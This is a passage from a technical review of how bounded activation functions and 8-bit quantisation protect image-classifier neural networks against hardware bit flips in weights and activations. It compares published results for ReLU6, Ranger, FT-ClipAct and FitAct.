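ReLU6 gave more protection on computer-generated scenes than on real ones. Iurada and colleagues corrupted whole stripes and blocks of layer outputs rather than flipping stored weights. On the computer-generated scenes, these faults lowered the ReLU network's score to 64.29% and the ReLU6 network's to 72.60%. On real scenes the scores were 51.59% and 55.12%, so ReLU6 recovered only a small part of the loss. With ReLU6, the share of critical errors, which alter at least 1% of pixels or make a class appear or disappear, fell from 19.2% to 12.2% on the computer-generated scenes but stayed at about 23% on the real ones.

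Cavagnero and colleagues obtained a similar pattern with ResNet44, an image classifier that they trained from scratch. Faults in layer outputs reduced the ReLU version's accuracy by more than 15 percentage points on average. ReLU6 alone reduced this drop by about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They then also injected faults during training and moved the activation function from after batch normalisation to directly after each convolution. With all three changes, the network scored 69.48% on clean CIFAR-100 images, compared with 69.53% for the original.

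Their new order, with batch normalisation after ReLU6, suits faults that occur during a convolution, because ReLU6 limits the error immediately. It seems less suitable for flips in stored parameters, because a corrupted γ could produce an enormous value that goes straight to the next layer.

### Using the largest normal activation as the ceiling

ReLU-A avoids the accuracy loss without retraining. Both ImageNet networks kept their original accuracy to two decimal places. Hong and colleagues propose setting the ceiling from the maximum activation on the validation images. If they also measured accuracy on those images, no normal activation could exceed its ceiling, so the unchanged accuracy was guaranteed. A new image could produce a higher activation, which ReLU-A would clip, but this should be rare if the validation images are typical.

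The disadvantage is a weaker guarantee, because with a ceiling of A, a corrupted activation can shift a total in the next layer by up to A|v|. If the largest normal activation in a layer is 60, the maximum shift for |v| = 0.05 rises from 0.3 to 3. In AlexNet, ReLU-A left almost twice as many vulnerable parameters as ReLU6. In VGG16, the share of vulnerable parameters was 11.67% with ReLU6 and 12.14% with ReLU-A, a difference small enough to be chance in samples of 20,000. The lower ceiling therefore reduced VGG16's accuracy by 26 points with little or no added protection.

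A single ceiling per layer also has to be high enough for the layer's most active unit, so a unit whose activation normally stays at or below 2 can still jump to 60. Later methods such as *FitAct* (2021) therefore give each neuron its own limit.

### The unprotected last layer

Hong and colleagues found that ReLU6 did not protect the last layer of the MNIST network, which has no ReLU to replace. This layer passes its class scores to softmax, a function that converts them into probabilities without changing their order. If a corrupted weight gives one class a score of 10³⁷, softmax gives that class a probability of 1. Capping the scores would not solve the problem, because the corrupted class would have the maximum score and still beat or tie with every other class.

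The counts of vulnerable parameters fit this explanation. The last layer of the MNIST base network connects 50 units to ten classes, so it has 510 parameters (500 weights and ten biases), or 2.3% of the network's total. After training with ReLU6, 313 parameters remained vulnerable, and all of them could belong to the last layer. With ReLU6 swapped in, 542 were vulnerable, so at least 32 of them were in other layers.

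Tanh left 507 vulnerable parameters, almost exactly the number in the last layer. Its range is narrower than that of ReLU6, so it should limit errors in the earlier layers at least as well, because a corrupted activation can shift a total in the next layer by at most 2|v|. But Tanh activations can be negative, so an enormous negative weight in the last layer produces an enormous positive score whenever its input is negative, as with PReLU. This makes nearly every weight in the layer vulnerable, whereas with ReLU6 an enormous negative weight can only rule out one class. Hong and colleagues did not publish the counts for each layer, so this explanation is an inference from the totals.

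A similar calculation suggests that the two ImageNet networks remain vulnerable in different layers. Their last layers have 4.1 million parameters each. These make up 6.7% of AlexNet, so if roughly half of them are positive and vulnerable, they could account for the entire 2.8% that remained vulnerable with ReLU6. In VGG16 they make up only 3.0% of the network, so most of its 11.67% must come from earlier layers. Convolution weights probably contribute, since they are 10.6% of VGG16's parameters and only 4.0% of AlexNet's. If only the positive ones were vulnerable, they could not account for the whole difference, so some weights in VGG16's earlier fully connected layers are probably vulnerable too.

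Some networks that use ReLU6 also have unprotected layers in the middle, with no ceiling on their outputs. Each block of MobileNetV2 has three convolutions, and Sandler and colleagues put ReLU6 after only the first two. They left the third without an activation function because adding one reduced accuracy by several percent. A corrupted weight in that third convolution can send a huge value to every channel at the start of the next block, where ReLU6 would turn most outputs into 0 or 6. Many of the blocks also have shortcut connections, which add a block's input to its output and would carry the huge value further.

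An attacker who can choose which bit to flip needs only one vulnerable parameter, and about 1.7 million remain in AlexNet with ReLU6 (2.8% of its parameters) and about 16.8 million in VGG16 with ReLU-A. The activation bounds help more against a random flip, reducing the chance of serious damage about 17-fold in AlexNet and about 3.4-fold in VGG16. Hong and colleagues concluded that a Rowhammer attacker could still do damage but would succeed less often. They did not repeat their simulated attack on the bounded networks, so they could not say how much less often.

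## Activation bounds fitted to each layer or neuron

A ceiling of 6 suits some layers much better than others. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest activation recorded in each layer of three ImageNet classifiers. The maxima ranged from 1 to 45 in ResNet-50, from 20 to 360 in VGG-16 and from 65 to 170 in AlexNet. ReLU6 would therefore clip normal activations in every layer of VGG-16 and AlexNet, which fits the large accuracy losses that Hong and colleagues saw in those two networks.

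ReLU-A avoided these losses by using each layer's own maximum, but a ceiling of 360 still allows large errors. Three later methods were designed to get more protection from fitted bounds. *FT-ClipAct* (2019), by Hoang, Hanif and Shafique, replaces excessive activations with 0 and searches for a good threshold in each layer. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020), by Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, presents Ranger, which caps activations and also adds caps between the activation functions. *FitAct*, by Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, learns a separate bound for each neuron.

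### Capping and zeroing

Let T be the upper bound of a layer that uses ReLU. Ranger caps an excessive value at the bound:

cap(x) = min(max(0, x), T)

FT-ClipAct treats an excessive value as a fault and removes it:

zero(x) = x if 0 ≤ x ≤ T, and 0 otherwise

Suppose T is 60 and a unit in the next layer multiplies the activation by 0.05. The table gives the bounded activation in three cases, with the resulting shift in that unit's total in brackets.

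| Case | Correct activation | Value before the bound | Capping | Zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, weak activation | 0.345 | 4.3 × 10³⁷ | 60 (2.98) | 0 (0.017) |
| Fault, strong activation | 50 | 4.3 × 10³⁷ | 60 (0.5) | 0 (2.5) |
| No fault, unusually strong activation | 62 | 62 | 60 (0.1) | 0 (3.1) |

If the correct activation is a, capping leaves an error of T − a and zeroing leaves an error of a, so zeroing is more accurate whenever a is below T/2. This is usually true in a ReLU network, because many activations are exactly 0 and the bound comes from the most active unit in the layer. But if a new image produces an activation just above T without any fault, zeroing removes one of the strongest signals in the layer, while capping barely changes it.

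The difference is larger when a corrupted convolution weight affects most of a channel. In the earlier example with 25 connecting weights of 0.05, a channel stuck at 60 shifts a total in the next layer by up to 75, compared with 7.5 under ReLU6. Zeroing the channel removes only what it normally contributes.

Capped errors also tend to add up, because they all push activations upwards. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) analyses the same effect for errors in weights. Independent errors partly cancel, so their combined variance grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but if the errors share a direction, the squared error grows with the square of that number. The paper ranks bounded activation functions above ReLU for large errors such as exponent flips.

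Neither function can correct an error that stays below the bound. If the bound is above 40 and a fault changes an activation from 0.3 to 40, both let it through.

### Searching for a threshold in each layer

In FT-ClipAct, Hoang and colleagues run a trained network on sample images and record the largest activation in each layer. They replace every ReLU with the zeroing function, using the layer's recorded maximum as the first threshold. They then look for a better threshold for each layer by injecting random bit flips into that layer's weights.

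To compare thresholds, they plot accuracy against the bit error rate r and measure the area under the curve:

AUC(T) = ∫ accuracy(T, r) dr

A threshold scores well if the network stays accurate over a wide range of error rates. The program measures accuracy at a few error rates and estimates the area under the accuracy curve from those points.

*Self-Supervised Pretraining and Quantization for Fault Tolerant Neural Networks* (Milazzo, Fosson and colleagues, 2025) reimplements the search and describes its steps. The search starts with the interval from 0 to the layer's maximum and divides it into three equal parts, which gives four candidate thresholds. For a maximum of 60, these are 0, 20, 40 and 60. If 40 has the largest area, the next interval runs from 20 to 60 and the candidates are 20, 33.3, 46.7 and 60. Each such round shortens the interval by a third, so ten rounds reduce it from 60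 to about 1. The search works best if the area has a single peak, since an early round could otherwise discard the best region.

Hoang and colleagues tested the method by flipping random bits in stored weights. At a bit error rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 69.36% accuracy over 50 runs with the method and 51.16% without protection. Its accuracy without bit flips was 72.8%, so the method recovered about 84% of the lost accuracy. At this error rate, a float32 network with 2.5 million parameters would have about 40 flipped bits, one or two of them top exponent bits.

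This search can reduce a network's accuracy without faults, because the area under the curve gives that accuracy no special weight. Iurada and colleagues pointed out that the chosen threshold can lie below the largest activation seen in training, which changes the network's behaviour even without faults. Milazzo and colleagues found that, on ImageNet, the searched thresholds considerably reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with no flipped bits. In some blocks of the network, more than 10% of activations exceeded the threshold and became 0. Milazzo and colleagues believe they were the first to report this problem, which earlier tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had not revealed.

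The error rates they used in the search, from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, may have contributed. If the horizontal axis is linear, two-thirds of its width lies above 10⁻⁵ and only about 3% lies below 10⁻⁶. The search could then select a threshold that helped slightly at extreme error rates, even if it did serious harm in normal use.

### Ranger and faults in computation

For Ranger, Chen and colleagues set each layer's bound to the maximum activation observed on a random 20% of the training data. For VGG16, the maxima had stabilised with that much data, and fault-free values on unseen images exceeded the bounds in only 5 of 50,000 cases.

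Ranger's main addition to ReLU-A is to protect the operations between activation functions. Suppose the first ReLU in a network has a bound of 10, the second has a bound of 1,000, and a fault changes the output of a pooling operation between them from 2 to 1,026. If only the ReLUs have caps, the next convolution can spread the error to all its outputs, and the second ReLU reduces each of them only to 1,000. Pooling values of at most 10 cannot produce a value above 10, so Ranger also caps the pooling output at 10. The later outputs are then 10 instead of 1,000. Ranger caps the outputs of operations that reshape or join arrays in the same way, using the wider range when the joined arrays have different bounds.

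Chen and colleagues tested Ranger on six image classifiers and two networks that steer a car from camera images, Nvidia's Dave and Comma.ai's model. In each trial, they flipped one random bit in the output of a random operation outside the last layer. They used ten inputs per network, all of which the network handled correctly when no bits were flipped. A fault counted as output corruption if it changed the predicted class or moved the steering angle by more than a threshold of 15, 30, 60 or 120 degrees.

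Ranger reduced the share of faults that corrupted the output from 14.92% to 0.44% in the classifiers and from 23.76% to 2.49% in the driving networks. In one case, a fault changed a steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°, and Ranger brought it back to 156.91°. When two to five bits flipped at once, Ranger reduced the share from 47.55% to 0.87% in two classifiers and from 58.38% to 6.97% in the driving networks. Ranger did not lower the accuracy of any of the eight networks when no faults occurred.

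The driving average combines very different results for the two networks. Ranger reduced corruption from 24.98% to 0.49% in the Comma.ai network, but only from 20.42% to 7.35% in Dave. Chen and colleagues attribute Dave's smaller improvement to its final operation, an arctangent that gives the angle in radians, and they trained a second version that outputs degrees. The published average of 23.76% appears to use this second version, since the original Dave and Comma.ai figures average 22.70% without Ranger and 3.92% with it.

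These figures do not measure how well Ranger protects stored weights, because Chen and colleagues assumed that error correction protects memory and that faults occur only during computation. A computation fault begins with one wrong number, whereas a flipped convolution weight corrupts many activations at once.

Chen and colleagues also used a different number format from the 2019 survey, 32-bit fixed point instead of float32. Fixed-point numbers are integers multiplied by a fixed scale, so they have no exponent bits and no flip can produce a number like 10³⁷. In a second test with 16-bit fixed-point numbers, Ranger reduced corruption from 15.11% to 0.93%. Chen and colleagues expected similar benefits at 8 bits, although Abumandour and colleagues later found that Ranger did not reduce the success rate of chosen flips in int8 networks.

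### What tighter bounds cost

Chen and colleagues also tested bounds below the maximum. They took the second version of Dave, set each bound at a percentile of the activations recorded in training, and measured the model's steering error with no faults present.

| Bound | Root-mean-square error | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 6.07° | 2.65° |
| 99.9th percentile | 8.57° | 2.88° |
| 99th percentile | 12.37° | 4.08° |
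| 98th percentile | 13.94° | 4.88° |

Setting the bound at the 99.9th percentile reduced the share of faults that moved the steering by more than 120 degrees from 2.23% to 0.27%. Averaged over all four thresholds, corruption was 2.9%, compared with 22.54% without protection. Chen and colleagues describe the accuracy loss as marginal. That is reasonable for the average deviation, which rose by only 9%, but the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors, rose by 41%. The tighter bound probably left most frames almost unchanged and caused much larger steering errors in a few. This would be a poor tradeoff for a car, because it would risk those errors on every journey to protect against a rare fault.

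They also retrained five networks to compare Ranger with Hong and colleagues' proposal to replace ReLU with Tanh. On average, Ranger prevented 97.05% of the corruption and the Tanh replacement prevented 31.54%. The Tanh average seems to include networks that already used Tanh, where the replacement could change nothing. In the networks that had used ReLU, Tanh reduced corruption, but much less than Ranger. With Tanh, between 4.76% and 9.48% of faults still moved the steering by more than 120 degrees, compared with at most 0.27% with Ranger.

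The test conditions in this comparison also favour Ranger. Hong and colleagues designed their defence for flips in stored weights, whereas the test used faults in computation, many of which occur after the activation function. The comparison also does not show how much Tanh lowers clean accuracy, because Chen and colleagues report only the reduction in corruption. In Hong and colleagues' small MNIST network, training with Tanh lowered accuracy by about 0.9 percentage points.

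### Weight faults and neuron faults

Geissler and colleagues tested capping and zeroing against weight faults and neuron faults in float32 versions of ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet, using 1,000 ImageNet images from 20 classes. A weight fault was a bit flip in a stored weight that stayed in place for all the images. For neuron faults, they flipped a bit in a layer's output and chose a new fault for each image. Karthik Pattabiraman, one of Ranger's inventors, co-wrote the study.

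Without protection, flipping one random bit in a weight changed 1.8% to 2.4% of correct classifications, and flipping one in a layer's output changed 1.3% to 1.6%. The top exponent bit caused more than 99% of the errors from weight faults. It caused 96% of the errors from faults in layer outputs in ResNet-50, but 40% in VGG-16 and 25% in AlexNet.

The difference arises because activations are often larger than weights. In float32, the number 20 has the exponent field 10000011. Its top exponent bit is already 1, so flipping that bit makes the number tiny. Flipping the next bit multiplies it by 2⁶⁴, giving about 3.7 × 10²⁰. A bound on activations can catch this error as easily as one caused by flipping the top bit from 0 to 1.

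To compare defences, Geissler and colleagues flipped only sign and exponent bits, one or ten at a time. Ten weight faults changed at least 50% of classifications in the unprotected networks, and ten neuron faults changed at least 32%. Zeroing reduced these rates to about 1% or less for weight faults and below 0.5% for neuron faults. Capping worked nearly as well against neuron faults, except in AlexNet, but was much less effective against weight faults, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet.

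This is consistent with the numerical example. A neuron fault leaves one activation at the bound, which the next layer can often tolerate, while a weight fault can leave much of a channel at the bound. The paper notes that VGG-16 and AlexNet have fewer layers than ResNet-50. These two networks also have much higher bounds, which may matter more, since faulty values capped at 170 do more harm than those capped at 10.

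Chen and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about zeroing. When they replaced out-of-range values with 0 in VGG16, the network got three of five inputs wrong. Five inputs are too few to generalise from, and the result is hard to reconcile with their finding that normal values hardly ever exceeded the bounds. Geissler and colleagues' evidence is much stronger, at least when T is the layer's maximum.

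Two other methods try to reconstruct the lost values instead of always setting them to zero. The first uses the size of the corrupted activation to estimate which bit flipped. It replaces a value above T × 2⁶⁴ with 0, a value between 2T and T × 2⁶⁴ with 2, and a value between T and 2T with T. This worked about as well as zeroing against both weight and neuron faults. The second replaces the excessive values in a channel with the average of the healthy channels at the same positions, which was highly effective against weight faults but less so against many neuron faults. Neither method clearly improved on zeroing, so the extra computation seems hard to justify.

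The low error rates exclude runs in which a layer produced infinity or NaN. Geissler and colleagues counted these separately because a system can detect them and stop or try again. After a weight fault, trying again helps only if the system first reloads the damaged weight. With ten weight faults, runs with infinity or NaN made up 22% of cases in VGG-16 and 26% in AlexNet, and the bounds did not reduce either figure. In ResNet-50, the bounds reduced them from 15% to 0.2%.

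*Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* found a similar gap in networks with S-shaped bounded activation functions. Almost all the remaining errors from flips in the top exponent bit occurred when the flip turned a parameter between 1 and 2 in magnitude into NaN.

### A bound for every neuron

Ghavami and colleagues developed FitAct after recording each neuron's largest output in the second layer of a VGG16. The maxima varied widely, so no single threshold could suit the whole layer. At a bit error rate of 10⁻⁵, lowering the layer's threshold improved accuracy until it removed too many normal values. Accuracy without faults then fell sharply.

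The simplest version of FitAct gives neuron i its own threshold, λᵢ, and sets any higher value to 0. Setting all the thresholds by hand would be impractical, so Ghavami and colleagues learn them with gradient descent, the usual method for training networks. A sudden drop to 0 gives this method no useful information about which way to move the threshold. They therefore use a smooth version:

FitReLU(x) = max(0, x / (1 + e^(c(x − λᵢ))))

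The positive number c controls how steeply the output falls near the threshold. If λᵢ is 2 and c is 10, an input of 1 gives an output of almost exactly 1, an input of 2 gives 1, and an input of 3 gives about 0.0001. The published formula is equivalent if its coefficient k is −c. With a positive k, it would suppress small activations and keep large ones.

The method has two stages. First, the network trains normally with ReLU. Then FitReLU replaces ReLU, each threshold starts at that neuron's largest activation on the training data, and a second round of training adjusts only the thresholds. It minimises

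L = L_accuracy + (ζ/N) × (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_N²)

where L_accuracy is the ordinary training loss, N is the number of neurons and ζ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term pulls every threshold down, and pulls harder on large ones. The first resists when a lower threshold would make predictions worse. Ghavami and colleagues also set a limit on how much clean accuracy the network may lose, which the area under FT-ClipAct's curve does not provide.

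The tests used AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with random bit flips in the stored parameters, including the new thresholds. The CIFAR-10 results for two of the networks at a bit error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ were as follows.

| Network | Clean accuracy | FitAct | FT-ClipAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 95.03% | 84.81% | 52.47% |
| VGG16 | 93.57% | 90.28% | 61.63% |

This rate would cause about 1,400 flips in the CIFAR-10 version of VGG16 that Hong and colleagues tested, which has 14.7 million parameters. Ranger gave almost no protection at this rate. VGG16's accuracy fell considerably at rates above 10⁻⁷ with Ranger, but held up to about 10⁻⁶ with FT-ClipAct and was still acceptable at 10⁻⁵ with FitAct.

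Ranger succeeded against faults in computation but not against faults in stored parameters. Ghavami and colleagues, like Geissler and colleagues, attribute this to capping, which replaces a faulty value with a large positive number that continues through the network.

The advantage over FT-ClipAct is harder to interpret because Ghavami and colleagues describe that method as setting each layer's threshold to its largest activation, without mentioning the search for a lower one. If their experiments also left out the search, the comparison understates FT-ClipAct's performance. Otherwise, the gap should mainly reflect the finer thresholds, since both methods remove excessive values.

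The parameters were 32-bit fixed-point numbers with 15 bits before the binary point and 16 after it. The highest of the 15 bits is worth 16,384, so the largest errors are much smaller than in float32. However, flipping any of the 15 can add at least 1 to a small positive weight, whereas float32 has only one really dangerous bit. A fixed-point network therefore has many more moderate errors at the same bit error rate. Moderate errors are more likely than large ones to stay below a layer's bound, so this format probably favours FitAct's lower thresholds.

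### Running time and memory

All three methods add far less computation than running every calculation three times and taking a majority vote, which adds about 200%. They differ mainly in the preparation they require.

| Method | Preparation | Cost in use |
|---|---|---|
| FT-ClipAct | About two days of searching on ImageNet | One comparison with a threshold per activation |
| Ranger | About an hour to record the bounds of VGG16 | 0.1% to 1.6% more arithmetic |
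| FitAct | 1 to 21 minutes of extra training on CIFAR-10 | 4.5% to 11.1% more time, 0.6% to 5.4% more memory |

The search by Milazzo and colleagues took two days, even though they had reduced the work by using only 4,800 images at each step. Ranger added 0.53% to the arithmetic on average, but 2.4% to the measured running time, which rose from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds. Simple operations can take longer than their share of the arithmetic suggests, because software has to launch them and move their data. In the programming library PyTorch, for example, Geissler and colleagues needed one operation for capping and three for zeroing.

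FitAct is slower because it evaluates an exponential for every activation, and it needs more memory because it stores a threshold for every neuron. The extra training took about 6% as long as the original training.

### Comparisons on newer networks

Two studies from 2025 tested these methods under conditions their inventors had not used. *Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs* (Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues, 2025) used five small networks suited to portable devices. It compared Ranger with Adaptive Clipper, which bounds the activation functions and then retrains the whole network. It also included a ReLU6 design that applies the activation function before batch normalisation, as Cavagnero and colleagues had done.

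| Network | Original clean accuracy | Ranger | Adaptive Clipper | ReLU6 design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | 98.00% | 98.00% | 98.00% | 97.00% |
| MnasNet | 83.00% | 83.00% | 83.00% | 70.30% |
| MobileNetV2 | 78.99% | 78.99% | 74.46% | 84.36% |
| ResNet18 | 85.72% | 85.72% | 82.59% | 77.00% |
| SqueezeNet | 77.50% | 77.50% | 82.50% | 76.25% |

Ranger again preserved clean accuracy in every network. Retraining with Adaptive Clipper changed accuracy by up to about 5 percentage points in either direction, and retraining MnasNet with ReLU6 lowered it by nearly 13 points. Some of these differences probably come from the training runs themselves. For example, MobileNetV2 already used ReLU6, so a lower ceiling cannot explain its gain of 5 points.

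Esposito and colleagues also flipped single bits in float32 weights. In LeNet5, Adaptive Clipper reduced the share of flips that changed predictions from 3.31% to 0.85%, Ranger to 0.97% and the ReLU6 design to 1.84%. The benefits were smaller in MnasNet and MobileNetV2. Ranger added an estimated 7.5% to the computation in MnasNet, more than it added in Chen and colleagues' tests. Each layer of such a network does relatively little arithmetic, so the checks make up a larger share of the total.

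Milazzo and colleagues found that a network's earlier training can matter as much as the choice of bound. They compared ordinary training with self-supervised pretraining, in which a network first learns from unlabelled images. They flipped random bits in the fixed-point weights and biases of ResNet-50, and bounded activations by zeroing, with each layer's maximum as the threshold. On ImageNet, at a bit error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, ResNet-50 scored 1.9% after ordinary training and 35.5% after pretraining with a method called DINO. Without activation bounds, pretraining made little difference.

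FT-ClipAct's searched thresholds worked better at high error rates. At an error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, they gave 7.4% accuracy with ordinary training and 26.5% with DINO pretraining. The researchers suggest that pretraining spreads information more evenly across the weights. In the pretrained networks, fewer than 0.01% of activations generally exceeded the searched thresholds, so zeroing those activations removed less normal information.

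The better ImageNet result is far below the 84.81% that FitAct achieved with ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 at the same error rate. The methods differ, so the difference in task may not explain the whole gap. But Milazzo and colleagues also found large differences between tasks with the same method. On EuroSAT, a ten-class satellite image dataset, FT-ClipAct kept accuracy at about 92% at an error rate of 10⁻⁶, with or without self-supervised pretraining. By 3 × 10⁻⁵, all the ResNet-50 networks they tested on ImageNet and the satellite images had fallen to chance accuracy.

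## 8-bit weights against single and random bit flips

8-bit quantisation is meant to limit the damage a bit flip does to the weight itself, before the error reaches any activation function. A small test in 2019 supported this for single flips. In later experiments with hundreds of thousands of random flips, the protection depended heavily on the choice of quantisation scales and on how evenly the weights were spread.

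### The largest change one flip can make

Number the bits of a code from 0 at the low end. Flipping bit k changes the code by 2ᵏ, so it changes the weight by

change = scale × 2ᵏ

Suppose a tensor of m-bit codes has a largest magnitude of M and a symmetric range from −M to M. Its scale is M / (2ᵐ⁻¹ − 1), and flipping the top bit gives the largest change:

largest change = M × 2ᵐ⁻¹ / (2ᵐ⁻¹ − 1)

With symmetric two's-complement quantisation, a single bit flip changes a weight by at most about 1.01M with 8 bits and 1.14M with 4 bits, where M is the largest weight magnitude. Integer codes also cannot represent infinity or NaN, values that activation bounds often fail to stop.

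The table uses this to show how far each flip moves a weight in the earlier example, where an outlier raises a layer's largest magnitude from 0.5 to 5, and in the original layer at 4 bits.

| Flipped bit | 8 bits, M = 0.5 | 8 bits, M = 5 | 4 bits, M = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.504 | 5.04 | 0.571 |
| 2nd | 0.252 | 2.52 | 0.286 |
| 3rd | 0.126 | 1.26 | 0.143 |
| 4th | 0.063 | 0.63 | 0.071 |
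| 5th | 0.031 | 0.31 | – |
| 6th | 0.016 | 0.16 | – |
| 7th | 0.008 | 0.08 | – |
| 8th | 0.004 | 0.04 | – |

If a typical weight in this layer is 0.05, the worst flip changes it by ten times its size without the outlier and by a hundred times with it. With the outlier, flipping even the fourth-highest bit changes the weight more than flipping the top bit does without it.

Reducing weights from 8 bits to 4 hardly changes the most that a single flip can alter a weight. The average flip alters it about twice as much, because the 4-bit code has lost the bits that do the least damage. But the network also has half as many bits, so the same bit error rate produces half as many flips on average, and the expected change per weight is only about 7% larger.

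### LeNet5 with 8-bit and binarised weights

Hong and colleagues tested low-precision weights on LeNet5, one of their small MNIST networks. They compared float32, int8 and binarised versions, flipping every bit without any of the survey's shortcuts.

| LeNet5 version | Clean accuracy | Parameters | Vulnerable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 99.24% | 62,598 | 30,686 (49.0%) |
| int8 | 99.03% | 62,600 | 0 |
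| Binarised | 98.39% | 62,286 | 623 (1.0%) |

None of the roughly 500,000 bits in the int8 LeNet5 caused a relative accuracy drop above 10% when flipped alone. This fully answers the question about single flips, but only for this network. The result held even in the first layer, which has only six filters of 25 weights each, so flipping a top bit there can badly distort a sixth of the layer's output.

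For the binarised version, they used XNOR-Net, which reduces weights to −1 or 1. They report that it left the first convolutional layer unconverted. That layer has 150 weights and contained 150 of the vulnerable parameters, so probably all its weights were vulnerable. Another 420 vulnerable parameters were in the last layer, exactly half of its 840 weights. Half is a typical share for float32 weights, whereas switching one of a unit's 84 weights between −1 and 1 should rarely reduce accuracy by 10%. The last layer therefore probably stayed in float32 too, although the paper mentions only the first. If so, over 90% of the remaining vulnerable parameters were ones that the method had not binarised.

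The clean accuracies are less reliable than the counts. The float32 row has the same numbers of parameters and vulnerable parameters as the survey's LeNet5 with dropout and batch normalisation, not the plain LeNet5, but it lists an accuracy of 99.24% where the survey gives 99.05% for that variant. Depending on which figure is right, the int8 version misclassified either two or 21 more of the 10,000 test images than the float32 version. The int8 and binarised networks were also adapted from other programmers' code, so some of the difference may not be due to precision.

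One small network on an easy task is weak evidence about int8 networks in general. MNIST leaves a lot of room for error because its ten digits look very different from one another. The count would also exclude a flip that lowers accuracy by 9%, and the test does not cover combinations of flips.

### Quantising without retraining

Hong and colleagues doubted that quantisation was practical, because training a large model from scratch can take a week on a supercomputing cluster. This objection holds only if the network has to be trained with low-precision weights. Post-training quantisation rounds the weights of a network that has already been trained. The TensorFlow page they cite for low-precision training is in fact about post-training quantisation.

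Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, compared 8-bit quantisation throughout training with quantisation only afterwards, using a CIFAR-10 classifier with 5.5 million weights. Clean accuracy was 95.68% with quantisation during training, 95.73% with quantisation afterwards and 95.66% without quantisation. At a bit error rate of 1%, the two int8 versions scored 67.95% and 69.42%, a difference well within the variation between error patterns.

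The effort of retraining is therefore not a good reason to avoid plain int8 weights, at least in this network. It is a better reason to avoid the stronger protection described below, which requires changes to training. An existing network would need at least some further training to benefit from it.

### Random flips in low-voltage memory

Stutz and colleagues mainly wanted to save energy by running a chip's memory at low voltage. The share of memory cells that fail rises exponentially as the voltage falls. In the memory they studied, tolerating a bit error rate of 1% would cut the energy per access by roughly 30%. At that error rate, 13.5% of 64-bit words would contain two or more flips, too many for common error-correcting codes to repair.

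They simulated these failures by flipping each stored bit independently with the same probability. Each result is an average over 50 random patterns, which they reused for every network to keep the comparisons fair. At a rate of 1%, about 440,000 of the CIFAR-10 network's 44 million bits flip, including 55,000 top bits. One weight in 13 then has at least one flipped bit.

Random bit flips distort the weights far more than rounding does. A follow-up paper, *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021), measures this with the ratio of the squared weights to the squared errors. The ratio was about 2,300 with 8-bit rounding alone and slightly below 1 with 1% of bits flipped. Both figures fit the scale formula if a typical weight is about a tenth as large as the largest one, as in the earlier example.

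### How the quantisation scheme changes robustness

There are several ways to choose the scales and codes for an int8 network. Stutz and colleagues started with a single scale for the whole network, then made four changes one at a time, training a separate network for each version.

| 8-bit scheme | Clean accuracy | 0.05% of bits flipped | 0.5% flipped | 1% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scale for the network | 95.37% | 13.99% | 9.29% | 9.43% |
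| Separate scales for each layer | 95.64% | 94.49% | 75.24% | 27.35% |
| Asymmetric ranges | 95.64% | 93.53% | 59.22% | 23.28% |
| Unsigned codes | 95.58% | 93.03% | 83.00% | 45.43% |
| Rounding to the nearest code | 95.68% | 94.90% | 88.72% | 67.95% |

The quantisation schemes have almost the same accuracy without bit flips, but at a bit error rate of 0.5% their accuracy ranges from chance to almost 89%. Someone who chose a scheme by clean accuracy alone could easily pick a fragile one.

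Giving each layer its own scale made the biggest difference at low error rates. With a single scale, the layer with the largest weights sets the step for all the others, as the outlier did in the earlier example. In these networks, the first and last layers usually had much larger weights than the rest.

An asymmetric range runs from a layer's smallest weight to its largest, rather than equally far on both sides of zero. If the weights lie between −0.1 and 0.5, this reduces the largest change a single bit flip can cause from about 0.50 to 0.30. Yet accuracy fell when Stutz and colleagues made this change. At the higher error rates, it recovered only when they replaced signed codes (−127 to 127) with unsigned ones (0 to 254). They suggest that the sign bit is misleading when the code's sign no longer matches the weight's.

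That explanation is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. Apart from a shift of one code, the signed and unsigned encodings of a number differ only in their top bit, which is inverted. Flipping a given bit moves the weight by the same distance in the same direction in both, so the encoding should hardly matter when 0-to-1 and 1-to-0 flips are equally likely. Differences between training runs or software details may better explain the gain.

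The final change is to round each weight to the nearest integer. Software often drops the fraction instead, so 39.69 becomes 39 rather than 40. At 8 bits, rounding raised accuracy at a 1% error rate from 45.43% to 67.95%. The effect was larger at 4 bits. With weight clipping, explained below, a network that dropped fractions had a clean accuracy of 94.19%, but scored 9.54% after 0.01% of its bits had flipped. With rounding, it scored 94.51%.

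Stutz and colleagues conclude that a network can learn to compensate for dropped fractions in training, but that bit flips disrupt this. Their figures suggest another problem as well, because the 4-bit network that dropped fractions scored almost exactly the same at every error rate from 0.01% to 1.5%. One possible cause is that the test quantised the weights a second time. Tiny errors in floating-point arithmetic can turn a stored 7 into 6.9999999, and dropping the fraction then gives 6. At 4 bits, that moves the weight by a seventh of the largest magnitude. The 8-bit results show a milder version of this pattern. Without rounding, the network with unsigned codes lost 2.2 percentage points between no flips and an error rate of 0.01%, but only 0.4 more by 0.05%. Rounding is still the safer choice, but these figures may exaggerate how much it helps against the flips themselves.

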